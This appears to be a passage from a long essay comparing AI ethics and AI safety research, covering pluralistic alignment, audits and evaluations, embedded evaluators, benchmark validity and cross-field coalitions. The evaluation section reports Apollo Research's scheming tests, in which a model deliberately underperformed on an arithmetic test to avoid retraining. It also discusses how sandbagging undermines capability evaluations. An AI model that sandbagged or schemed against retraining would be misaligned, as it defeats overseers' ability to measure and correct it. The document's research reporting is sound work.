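*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) records who preferred what instead of seeking a consensus. The researchers had 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, hold 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and rate the answers. Participants could discuss anything, but the researchers encouraged them to raise their own values and subjects that people in their communities disagreed about. The dataset gives developers a detailed profile of the person who made each rating, although the sample still leaned towards white, Western and educated people and included only English speakers.

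Most participants agreed that answers should be factual, fluent and helpful, with average importance ratings between 86 and 89 out of 100. They disagreed widely about whether a model should reflect their own values, and the average rating was 54. The preferences people stated beforehand were also only weakly related to what they rated highly in conversation. A constitution written from people's stated principles and a reward model trained on their ratings could therefore produce different chatbots, even if both came from the same people.

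*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) describes three ways a model could reflect many views. An "Overton" model gives the whole range of reasonable answers. A "steerable" model adopts a particular perspective when asked. A "distributional" model gives each answer as often as people in a given population would, so if 60% of a country supports assisted dying, the model speaks in favour 60% of the time.

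Each approach has a difficulty. With an Overton model, somebody has to decide which answers are reasonable enough to include. A distributional model may match the spread of views in a country perfectly while each user hears only one side. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) makes the related criticism that a model can cover every view across its users and still give in whenever a user pushes back.

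Researchers have since tried to build such models:

- *VITAL* (2025) tested models on health questions that people answer differently. Simply prompting a model to cover several views worked better than a specialised method called Modular Pluralism, which combines a main model with others trained to represent particular communities.
- *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) describes four training experiments on open models. They varied who rated the answers, how fine the rating scale was, what happened to disagreements and which training algorithm the researchers used.
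- *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trained one small model to give several perspectives by itself.
- *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) has a language model construct demographic groups relevant to a question, write several perspectives for each, and combine them.

The last method can run without anyone from those groups taking part, which makes it cheap but leaves them unable to correct how the model represents them. The result also depends on how the groups are weighted. Suppose a policy is supported by 20% of a group that makes up 90% of the population and by 80% of a group that makes up the other 10%. Weighting the groups by size gives 26% support, weighting them equally gives 50%, and swapping their size-based weights gives 74%. *Demographic Pluralism* reports results for all three weightings, but a company releasing a product would have to choose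 one.

### Who chose the question

Many AI ethics researchers would object that this voting distracts from the more important power to write the question. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (2026) argues that a model can offer many answers and still rely on categories that the people affected didn't help choose. For example, if a company asks people to rate a chatbot's answers for "helpfulness" and "harmlessness", they can't use the ratings to say that the chatbot shouldn't be in their child's school.

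*Collective Constitutional AI* involved many such decisions. The researchers wrote 21 statements to start the discussion, seven of them directly inspired by Anthropic's constitution. They removed the statement "The AI should report illegal activity" because no change to the constitution could give the model that ability. They kept 95 ideas because Anthropic's constitution contained 95. These decisions were sensible, and the researchers doubted that the starting statements made much difference among the 275 that remained after moderation. But a company had already decided to build a chatbot before the participants began deciding how it should behave.

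One reply is that somebody makes these decisions anyway. Without a public process, a developer's staff choose the raters, the instructions and the way of combining ratings, and outsiders may never learn what they chose. Huang and colleagues listed their main decisions and published their data and code, so critics could check whether a different cut-off would have changed the result. This is an improvement, though people who can see a decision may still be unable to overturn it.

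*AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* suggests keeping minority views on record and reopening the rules when a model's answers conflict with people's experience. It also warns that participation can become unpaid work for the communities that companies consult. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) favours a variety of authorities over a single model meant to represent everyone. A religious school and a hospital could set different rules for their own systems. This would spread power, but it wouldn't settle disputes within either institution.

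### Whether plural values make a model safer

AI safety researchers worry that a developer could consult the whole world, write down its values fairly, and still fail to produce a model that follows them. *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had not yet studied how closely a model trained on a constitution follows its individual principles. Halpern and colleagues point out that even a reward model that combines people's views well may not produce a chatbot that does the same.

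A model's answers alone may not reveal which values it is using. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) compared how well models applied an organisation's values when making decisions. In one area, models with very different scores on this measure were about equally accurate, so accuracy was a poor guide to the values behind their answers. A model that secretly pursued its own goals would be much harder to detect, and no voting rule would help.

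This objection is correct, but disagreement among the people who train a model can also make it less safe. Siththaranjan and colleagues studied a dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. A reward model trained on both doesn't know which instruction a rater was following. The researchers tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, and on how well they picked the more helpful answer to ordinary questions:

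| Reward model trained on | Preferred the harmful answer to a jailbreak | Picked the more helpful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness ratings | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, with a range of scores and a cautious choice | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The method in the last row gives each answer a range of scores instead of one. Instructions for making a weapon might score very high with people rating helpfulness and very low with people rating harm, so their range is wide. The cautious choice is to judge each answer by the bottom of its range. This step is essential because the harmful answer scored higher 32.1% of the time when the researchers used the same model's average scores.

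This is good evidence that recording disagreement can help with a safety problem. But it comes from 2023 tests of reward models, and the disagreement was between two sets of instructions rather than between people with different values.

Some preferences probably shouldn't count at all. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) accepts that a single average is a poor guide to people's values, but argues that developers should first set limits that no amount of public support can override. It acknowledges that these limits would rule out a vast array of preferences that people have. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* also accepts that some views need limits, such as those that deny other people equal standing, and argues that the public should be able to see and contest how developers set those limits.

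The two papers therefore disagree more about who should set the floor than about whether to have one. Few people would want a vote on whether a chatbot may help make nerve gas. Advice on taking an illegal drug more safely is a harder case, because some people see it as help with a crime and others as a way to prevent deaths. A developer therefore has to decide whether to put the question to a vote.

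## Examining models and developers from outside

The public has to trust that a model follows its developer's rules unless someone outside the company can check. Both fields do this checking. AI ethics researchers usually call it an audit, meaning a structured examination against a stated standard, and often look for products that work worse for some groups. AI safety researchers usually call it an evaluation, and often look for dangerous things a model can do, such as helping to make a weapon or deceiving its supervisors.

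### An audit for unequal performance

The best-known audit is *Gender Shades* (2018), which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru presented at the first FAT* conference. Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company behind Face++ all sold software that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. Buolamwini and Gebru tested it in three steps:

1. They collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, because about 80% or more of the faces in two existing test sets had lighter skin.
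2. They labelled each face by gender and by skin type, using a six-point scale from dermatology.
3. They ran every photograph through each company's public service and counted the mistakes.

| Error rate | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

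Microsoft's software had an overall error rate of 6.3%, but it misclassified one in five darker-skinned women. A customer who saw only the average would not have known this.

All three companies released new versions within seven months. Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for AIES in 2019 and found that the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5% at Microsoft, 4.1% at Face++ and 17.0% at IBM. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for the same group. This is fairly good evidence that naming the companies made a difference, although two companies are a small comparison group and nobody had measured their earlier error rates.

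In June 2020 IBM stopped offering general-purpose facial recognition, and Amazon announced it would not let police use its software for a year. Microsoft said it did not sell the technology to American police departments and would not until a national law was in place. The audits probably contributed, but these decisions came during the protests over the murder of George Floyd. They also concerned whether the police should have the software at all, which an accuracy test can't settle.

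### An evaluation for dangerous capabilities

Developers publish the results of many evaluations in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model. Apollo Research tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, for strategic deception, sabotage and "in-context scheming". A model schemes in context if it learns from the material it is given that its goal conflicts with its developer's, and then secretly pursues its own. Apollo compared GPT-5.6 Sol with other recent OpenAI models and with versions saved before release.

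Apollo's published tests from December 2024 show how such an evaluation works. In one of them, the testers gave a model an arithmetic test and left a warning among its files that any model scoring above 50% would be retrained to lose its arithmetic ability. They also tested the same model when a high score would help it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 99% when a high score would help it and 34% when a high score would lead to retraining.

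Apollo had strongly nudged the models to pursue a goal, so these tests show that a model can scheme but give little evidence of how often it would. They also expose a weakness in capability evaluations. If a model can fail deliberately, a low score on a weapons test may mean either that the model can't help build weapons or that it didn't try.

OpenAI says outside teams use their own methods in such tests. But OpenAI decides what the results mean for a release. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* covers cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The company wrote it to meet Californian and European rules, which require a standard but leave much of its content to the developer.

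| | Gender Shades | Apollo's tests of GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard | The auditors | Apollo designs the tests, and OpenAI sets the rules for release |
| Access | The same as any customer's | Versions of the model from before its release |
| What counts as failure | A large gap between groups, with no fixed limit | Signs of deception or sabotage, which OpenAI weighs |
| Who must act | Nobody, though publicity puts pressure on the companies | OpenAI, under its own framework |

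Outsiders and developers can disagree about whether a model has failed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. But METR thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

### What an auditor can see

Buolamwini and Gebru needed no help from the companies because they were looking for a common failure. Rare failures are harder. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to one prompt in 10,000, an auditor who tries 1,000 random prompts has less than a 10% chance of seeing it:

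```
chance of seeing at least one failure = 1 − 0.9999^1000 ≈ 9.5%
```

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, a 2024 FAccT paper by Stephen Casper and colleagues, argues that auditors need to do more than send inputs and read outputs. With white-box access, they can also use the model's internal numbers to calculate which changes to a prompt push it towards a bad answer, or retrain it slightly to see whether safety training hid an ability without removing it. The paper also calls for "outside-the-box" access to training data, code, documentation and the company's own test results.

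Black-box tests can prove that a system is faulty, but they are poor evidence that it is safe. Discrimination can also be hard to detect from outside. Obermeyer and his co-authors could trace the health-care algorithm's bias to the outcome it was built to predict because they knew exactly what that outcome was.

The paper is also a rare case of AI safety researchers presenting an argument at AI ethics' main conference. Its authors include Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo, Max Tegmark and David Krueger. Two years later, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) linked to it and argued that even good access comes too late if it begins just before release. The Hugging Face break-in arose much earlier in development. A model can also do damage while only the company's staff are using it, and the danger depends partly on the company's monitoring, which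 can't be assessed by testing the model alone.

Auditors who work without a company's permission face a more basic problem, because the company can close their accounts or sue them. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, a March 2024 paper by Shayne Longpre and 22 co-authors, proposed that companies promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith and disclose flaws responsibly, much as many already do for people who report security bugs. Companies would also stop suspending these researchers' accounts, perhaps by letting universities or other independent bodies decide who qualifies. One co-author, the artist Reid Southen, had lost access to the image generator Midjourney after showing that it reproduced images from films.

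More than 350 people signed the accompanying open letter, including Julia Angwin, who led ProPublica's COMPAS investigation, and Raji. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who are sceptical of forecasts of AI catastrophe, co-wrote the paper with others including Alexander Robey and Patrick Chao, who develop jailbreaks, and Percy Liang, whose laboratory had received AI safety grants. The proposal drew on people close to both fields, though the letter's best-known supporters came more from AI ethics and technology policy. Its wording made agreement easy, since a safe harbour gives the same protection to someone who tests for racial stereotypes as to someone who tests for bomb-making instructions.

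### Evaluators inside the companies

AI safety evaluators gained much deeper access to developers' models in 2026. Early that year, four developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, for a pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The companies promised more access after the Hugging Face break-in.

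Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the six evaluators had company equipment and desks. The terms, which Dmytro Syzov (2026) quoted in a Ukrainian news report, compare the evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories, such as customer data and model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. Five days after the announcement, METR published a review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), written under older terms that gave Anthropic a veto.

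OpenAI followed on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors, whose tasks and terms appear in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and the passages quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

| Assessor | What it examines at OpenAI | An important limit |
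|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | It can report what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | The first phase covers only that run |
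| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking | It cannot publish results about internal-only models |

Sam Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its access isn't comparable. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo's team also has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Its principles for assessors include time to fix problems before publication, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026).

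Access doesn't guarantee that the public learns much. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. For this assessment, the company could redact any non-public information, while the policy it had announced in October covered only narrow categories. METR could still share its main conclusions. It found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI's own contribution to research explained most of the increase.

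Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the full report. On 4 December Pip White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused, writing that the missing material could help other AI developers move faster. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December.

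Funding is another weak point. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says there is no settled way to fund this kind of evaluation, though Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in it over five years. An evaluator that depends on a developer's business has a reason to stay on good terms with it. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, apart from the computing power, equipment and workspace it needs.

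### What auditors of discrimination get

No comparable programme exists for discrimination. OpenAI's four assessors study alignment, safeguards and monitoring, and the company's framework doesn't list discrimination among its main risk categories. The Californian law behind the framework, as passed in 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A model could unfairly reject thousands of job applicants without meeting that definition.

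Auditors who test for discrimination have occasionally had deep access to a company's systems. In 2021 Christo Wilson and colleagues reported at FAccT on their audit of pymetrics, a hiring software company that gave them its source code and data. Pymetrics also paid for the audit, which covered a narrow set of questions, so it raised the same doubts about independence and scope as the new arrangements at AI companies.

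More often, these auditors rely on public products or on the law. Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit and publish the results. The auditor calculates:

```
impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest selection rate of any group
```

If software passes 60% of men and 45% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. That is below the four-fifths mark that US regulators have long used as a warning sign of discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum ratio. For the 2024 FAccT paper *Null Compliance*, Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found only 18 published audits. They couldn't tell how many of the rest had broken the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether their tools fall under it.

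AI safety evaluators have better access to a few companies, while at least one law requires companies to hire auditors who check for discrimination. Neither group can usually make a company change its product.

### Benchmarks that measure something else

Even an examiner with complete access needs a test that measures the right thing. AI ethics researchers have long criticised benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. In 2021 Raji, Emily Bender and colleagues argued that no fixed collection of tasks can measure "general" ability, and that developers who treat a few popular tests as measures of it will overstate what their models can do. The same year Su Lin Blodgett, Hanna Wallach and colleagues examined four tests of stereotyping in language models. Many of the tests' sentence pairs contained errors, compared groups that didn't match, or expressed no recognisable stereotype,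 so a model could improve its score without becoming less prejudiced.

AI safety researchers found a related problem in their own field. Richard Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, asked whether safety benchmarks measure anything beyond how capable a model is. They combined many models' results on ordinary tests into one capability score per model, then checked whether the models came in the same order on each safety benchmark. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 1, 2, 4, 3, 5 on a safety test. Two models differ by one place each, so the rank correlation is:

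```
1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n × (n² − 1))
= 1 − 6 × 2 / (5 × 24) = 0.9
```

Scores on some well-known benchmarks, including one on moral judgement and one on truthfulness, had correlations of around 0.8 with general capability. A company could therefore build a more capable model and advertise its higher scores on these benchmarks as progress on safety. Tests of social bias such as BBQ didn't follow this pattern. Dan Hendrycks, who co-wrote the paper, had helped create the moral-judgement benchmark, so he was partly criticising his own work.

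A benchmark that correlates highly with capability may still be useful. More capable models may really make fewer false statements, which benefits users whatever the cause. But a funder who wants to pay for safety work that wouldn't happen anyway should prefer problems that extra capability doesn't solve. Ren's test also resembles one of the seven aspects of validity that Jacobs and Wallach described, which concerns whether a measure has accidentally captured a different construct.

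Roytburg and Miller use "safetywashing" in a second sense, to mean treating benchmarks and red-teaming as substitutes for moral criteria. This is closer to the complaint AI ethics researchers usually make. A benchmark that measures something unrelated to capability would avoid Ren's criticism but could still be open to Roytburg and Miller's, because the people affected by the model had no say in what it measures.

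Better models make these problems more urgent. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to speeding up AI research are also getting harder to measure.

### Whose evidence counts

Neither field has fully adopted the other's standards of evidence, but the clearest movement has been on validity. In 2025 Andrew Bean and colleagues, some of them from Britain's AI Security Institute, reviewed the construct validity of 445 language-model benchmarks, including tests of reasoning and of safety. Only 16% of the benchmark papers used statistical tests to compare models. The review examined tests that AI safety researchers also rely on, using the kind of measurement theory that Jacobs and Wallach brought into fairness research.

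Both fields have borrowed their auditing methods mainly from elsewhere. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) asks developers to make specific safety claims that an evaluator can verify or disprove, and draws on independent auditing in other high-stakes industries. In a 2022 AIES paper, Raji and colleagues based proposals for AI oversight on financial and other audits. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest that the fields design evaluations and red-team systems together. An embedded team that already checks unreleased models for deception could do some of this with little extra work by also running paired résumés through them to test for bias.

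The two kinds of examination still require different kinds of trust from the public. Anyone with the photographs and a customer account could have checked Gender Shades, whereas readers of METR's report on Anthropic have to rely on METR's judgement of evidence they can't see. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, has said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Hugging Face is in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator.

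## Joint venues, coalitions and agreements

Auditors in the two fields rarely work on the same test, but people from both fields have spoken at the same conferences and signed the same letters. Attending the same event requires little agreement, and members of a coalition only have to agree on what they want to stop. Lasting joint work requires shared methods, so it is the best evidence of a trading zone between the fields.

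### Proposals to cooperate

The first proposals for cooperation came before the worst of the quarrel between the two fields. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, called it a mistake to treat the two sets of issues as disconnected. They argued that people concerned about the long term should care about present policies and collaborations, because these could change what happens later, and that people concerned about the present could use the other group's forecasts and contingency planning.

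The first offer is more attractive than the second. An AI safety researcher could accept the first without caring about bias for its own sake, but the second would give more forecasts to AI ethics researchers who distrust them.

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, made a more modest proposal based on an idea from constitutional law, the "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on what to do while still disagreeing about why. Countries with very different beliefs accepted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in this way. Stix and Maas recommend such agreements when a disagreement looks impossible to settle soon and people urgently need to act. The idea is close to what Galison called local coordination, but applied to policy.

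They suggested four subjects for such agreements:

- norms for publishing AI research that others could misuse
- international rules on military AI
- protecting public debate from AI-generated disinformation
- limits on opaque systems that steer what people see and do

An AI ethics researcher and an AI safety researcher could support the same transparency law for different reasons. The first might object to companies that watch and manipulate their customers, while the second might fear that a government could use the same tools to lock in its values indefinitely.

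Stix and Maas drew on three historical episodes. In 2003 a public argument between two nanotechnologists, Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley, helped turn their field into a caricature. Biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 agreed on standards for work with recombinant DNA. Scientists who opposed missile defences helped prepare the way for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Three selected cases can't show that unity causes success. The third may also support a narrower lesson, since those scientists had united against a particular weapon.

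They acknowledged that an agreement can break suddenly because nobody has worked out its limits, and that it can cut short a conversation that would have led both sides to a better policy. They thought the worst outcome was a vague agreement on something like "responsible AI", which hides the disagreement without producing a policy.

The proposals did not prevent the fields from fighting over the pause letter two years later. More recent proposals differ in how much unity they seek. Bristow and colleagues advise individuals on avoiding us-versus-them conflict. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest joint PhD programmes, shared peer-review standards, and workshops in which opponents argue under agreed rules. They want the fields to work on common problems, but leave open whether the communities or their worldviews should come together. Roytburg and Miller hope for "a coherent discipline".

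### A conference for both fields

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), a nonprofit formed in 2024, is the most direct attempt to bring the fields together in one organization. Its president is Stuart Russell, who helped draft the 2015 research agenda on robust and beneficial AI. IASEAI held its first conference at the OECD's headquarters in Paris on 6 and 7 February 2025, just before an intergovernmental summit on AI.

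The speakers came from both fields. ICT4Peace, a Swiss foundation that attended, lists Kate Crawford speaking on sustainability, Max Tegmark on "red lines" to keep AI under control, and Margaret Mitchell, whom Google had fired in 2021, on developing ethical AI. Less than nine years earlier, Crawford had called worry about superintelligence a distraction. The specialised tracks, however, leaned towards AI safety, with titles such as safety engineering, alignment, interpretability and controlling real systems.

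Accounts of the event differ in emphasis. *IASEAI '25* (2025), by the Center for AI Policy, a group that lobbied for AI safety laws, describes an audience made up mainly of people "already committed to AI safety". The group was complaining that opponents of regulation were missing, so this is weak evidence that AI ethics was missing too. Forrester's *Lessons From The Inaugural Conference*, by an attendee from the consulting firm, reports lively disagreement about bias. Some speakers thought bias was impossible to remove, while the philosopher Derek Leben proposed using John Rawls's theory of justice to rank and combine several measures of fairness.

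The same attendee counted Mitchell among the experts who thought nobody should pursue artificial general intelligence without knowing how to control it. The attendee was briefly summarizing what several people said, but the summary fits Mitchell's other work. That month she and colleagues at Hugging Face argued in a paper that developers should not build fully autonomous agents, because the risks to people grow with a system's autonomy. An AI ethics researcher can evidently reach a conclusion about control without the usual argument about superintelligence.

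One talk addressed concerns from both fields. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *The path to safe, ethical AI*, Evi Micha showed that the standard reward model violates basic principles for combining people's preferences, and proposed other rules for learning rewards. She applied a question about fair representation to a central method of alignment, though the theory she used comes from economics.

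The conference ended with a ten-point call to action, which included increasing public funding for research and preventing AI from disrupting institutions and society. The funding request is concrete enough for a government to accept or refuse, but the call to prevent disruption is closer to the vague agreement that Stix and Maas warned about.

The second conference drew more than 800 researchers from 65 countries to UNESCO's headquarters in Paris from 24 to 26 February 2026, according to Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm*. IASEAI (2026) received 300 research papers and accepted 92. It published 57 in full, in its first peer-reviewed proceedings, and only the titles and abstracts of the other 35.

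The organisers tried to keep the fields together by building the 15 parallel sessions around questions, such as how to protect vulnerable users or what part AI should play in war, and ending each with a discussion. At the first AIES conference in 2018, by contrast, alignment and fairness had consecutive sessions with separate panels. But a session on a broad question can still attract speakers from only one field. Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Safety & Ethics Presentation at UNESCO, Paris* describes a session on human values and social norms where speakers presented an index of AI and human rights, an index of AI and democratic values, and trends in AI governance.

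The published papers also rarely combine the two fields. Pages 369 to 723 of the proceedings contain 25 papers, ordered alphabetically by first author from Li to Scher, so they are a fairly arbitrary sample. Judging by the titles in IASEAI's list, at least six clearly belong to AI safety, including one on testing advanced models for stealth and one on an international agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence. About as many belong to AI ethics, including papers on bias in text and images and on whether AI companies exaggerate their environmental record. Several fit neither field, such as one that predicts foot complications in people with diabetes. The only title that names both fields is that of Roytburg and Miller's paper on how rarely the two fields work together.

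One of the 25 papers uses language models to judge how safely chatbots respond to users who show signs of psychosis, and checks the method against clinical standards. The paper combines a kind of evaluation common in AI safety with AI ethics' concern for people a product may fail. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite the association as an example of a hybrid community, but Kasirzadeh helped edit these proceedings and moderated a panel at the first conference, so their praise isn't independent.

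### "Sociotechnical" safety

Sociotechnical research examines a technology together with the people and institutions that use it. AI ethics researchers have long worked this way. In 2023 Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson argued in the journal Science that AI safety needed the same approach. The same year, Laura Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed testing AI systems at three levels: what a model can do, what happens when people use it, and how it affects society.

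A chatbot that recommends the wrong dose of a medicine has failed at the first level. The second level covers whether a tired parent notices the mistake, and the third covers whether a health service closes its advice line because people use chatbots instead.

The SoLaR workshop on socially responsible language models, held at NeurIPS in 2024, shows that the two fields mix, but only to a degree. The programme in SoLaR's *List of accepted papers* has separate talks on making models robust and on AI and culture, followed by a panel with Yoshua Bengio and Margaret Mitchell. Other shared conferences are similar in this respect, but SoLaR also had a talk on randomised trials inside the British government by Hannah Rose Kirk, who had led the PRISM study of people's preferences. According to SoLaR, one line of research examined how people use AI to find political information and whether it changes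 their beliefs, and the other examined whether chatbots influence people more when they seem human or adapt to the user.

In such a trial, researchers might randomly give people either a personalised chatbot or a plain one and compare what the two groups do. An AI safety researcher could use the result to study manipulation, and an AI ethics researcher could use it to study emotional dependence. This fits Galison's account, although the method comes from medicine and the social sciences rather than from either field. Government support also gives the work a better chance of lasting than a workshop would. But it doesn't guarantee a place for all of AI ethics, since Britain dropped bias from its AI institute's focus in 2025.

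The word "sociotechnical" alone is poor evidence of joint work between AI ethics and AI safety. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh left "sociotechnical AI safety" out of their comparison of the fields because they found it unclear what the term means in practice or how it differs from other AI safety work. They also wonder whether calls for a sociotechnical approach help explain why some AI safety papers discuss ethical concerns alongside safety concerns without integrating them.

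AI ethics researchers have also taken up subjects from AI safety in their own venues, which doesn't require them to work with AI safety researchers. *Algorithmic Fairness Across Alignment Procedures and Agentic Systems* (Tang, Ganesh and colleagues, 2026) made alignment methods and AI agents a subject for fairness research at a workshop at the ICLR machine-learning conference in April 2026. The *Accepted Papers* list from EAAMO, a conference on equity and access, includes work on aligning models with people who have different preferences and on how weak AI safety regulation can backfire.

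### Opposing federal limits on state laws

The broadest cooperation between the two fields began as a defence of state AI laws. In May 2025, Republicans in the US House of Representatives added a ten-year ban on enforcing state and local AI laws to a large budget bill. The ban threatened Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination and would also have blocked state rules on catastrophic risk.

Opponents organised several overlapping letters. In *Tech Workers, Teachers, Artists Oppose AI Preemption Measure* (2025), the progressive campaign group Demand Progress announced a letter from itself and more than 140 other organisations. Two days later Common Sense Media (2025), which campaigns for children's safety, published another from 77 groups. In June, more than 50 civil rights organisations, including the NAACP and Color Of Change, wrote to senators, according to Axios' *Civil rights groups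 urge Congress to oppose AI moratorium* (2025).

Campaigners represented the two fields more than researchers did. The privacy group EPIC (2025) quoted a sentence from the first letter that mentions both discrimination and "the unpredictable safety risks posed by this nascent industry". In their letter, The Leadership Conference and its civil rights allies relied on evidence familiar from AI ethics, pointing out that six of the seven people known to have been misidentified by facial recognition were Black.

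On the AI safety side, the leading signatories of a letter posted by the Senate Commerce Committee included Encode AI and Americans for Responsible Innovation, alongside Common Sense Media. Encode had already worked in both fields. It began in 2020 as a student campaign against a California ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with risk scores much like those COMPAS produces. In 2024 it co-sponsored SB 1047, California's bill on catastrophic risk.

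These groups didn't need a common theory to oppose the moratorium. The title of the Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium* almost defines an incompletely theorized agreement, in which parties support the same outcome without agreeing on why. The National Conference of State Legislatures, for example, objected that the ban would undermine the states' role in government and put children's privacy at risk.

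On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. The letters probably helped, but 17 Republican governors and many state attorneys general had also opposed the ban, so it is unclear how much difference the coalition made.

Quinlan's *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025) reported a second attempt that November. Demand Progress' *250+ Orgs to Congress* (2025) announced a larger letter against putting a ban on state AI laws in a defence bill. Demand Progress said the signatories included Mozilla, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and Friends of the Earth. Congress left the ban out, but in December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. EPIC has contested every federal attempt since then, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

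Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that by late November 2026 technology companies had lost the fight in the Senate and in Connecticut. Congress was considering a "floor", a national minimum that would normally let states go further.

A compromise would test the coalition more than another outright ban. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would override state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. A revised bill might address that objection but still leave workers without state protection from discrimination.

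Stix and Maas warned that a coalition can break suddenly, as a hypothetical Senate vote shows. Suppose a bill needs 60 of 100 votes, but 35 senators oppose it because of discrimination and another 25 because of catastrophic risk. It gets only 40 votes and fails. If its sponsors then add strict rules on catastrophic risk and win over the 25, it passes with 65. The senators worried about discrimination get nothing they wanted, although no one in the coalition has changed their views.

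### Two statements and a list of agreements

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. The signatories ranged from Steve Bannon to Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser, and more than 100,000 people eventually signed.

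The best-known computer scientists who signed the statement, Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and Russell, are closely associated with AI safety. Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar and ethicist who has advised the Vatican on AI, also signed, but he works mostly outside the community around FAccT and AIES. The introduction mentioned civil liberties and dignity as well as extinction, and the condition of public support resembles the demand in AI ethics for a say in what companies build. But the statement contained no demands about systems already in use, and it didn't stop the leading companies from developing more capable models.

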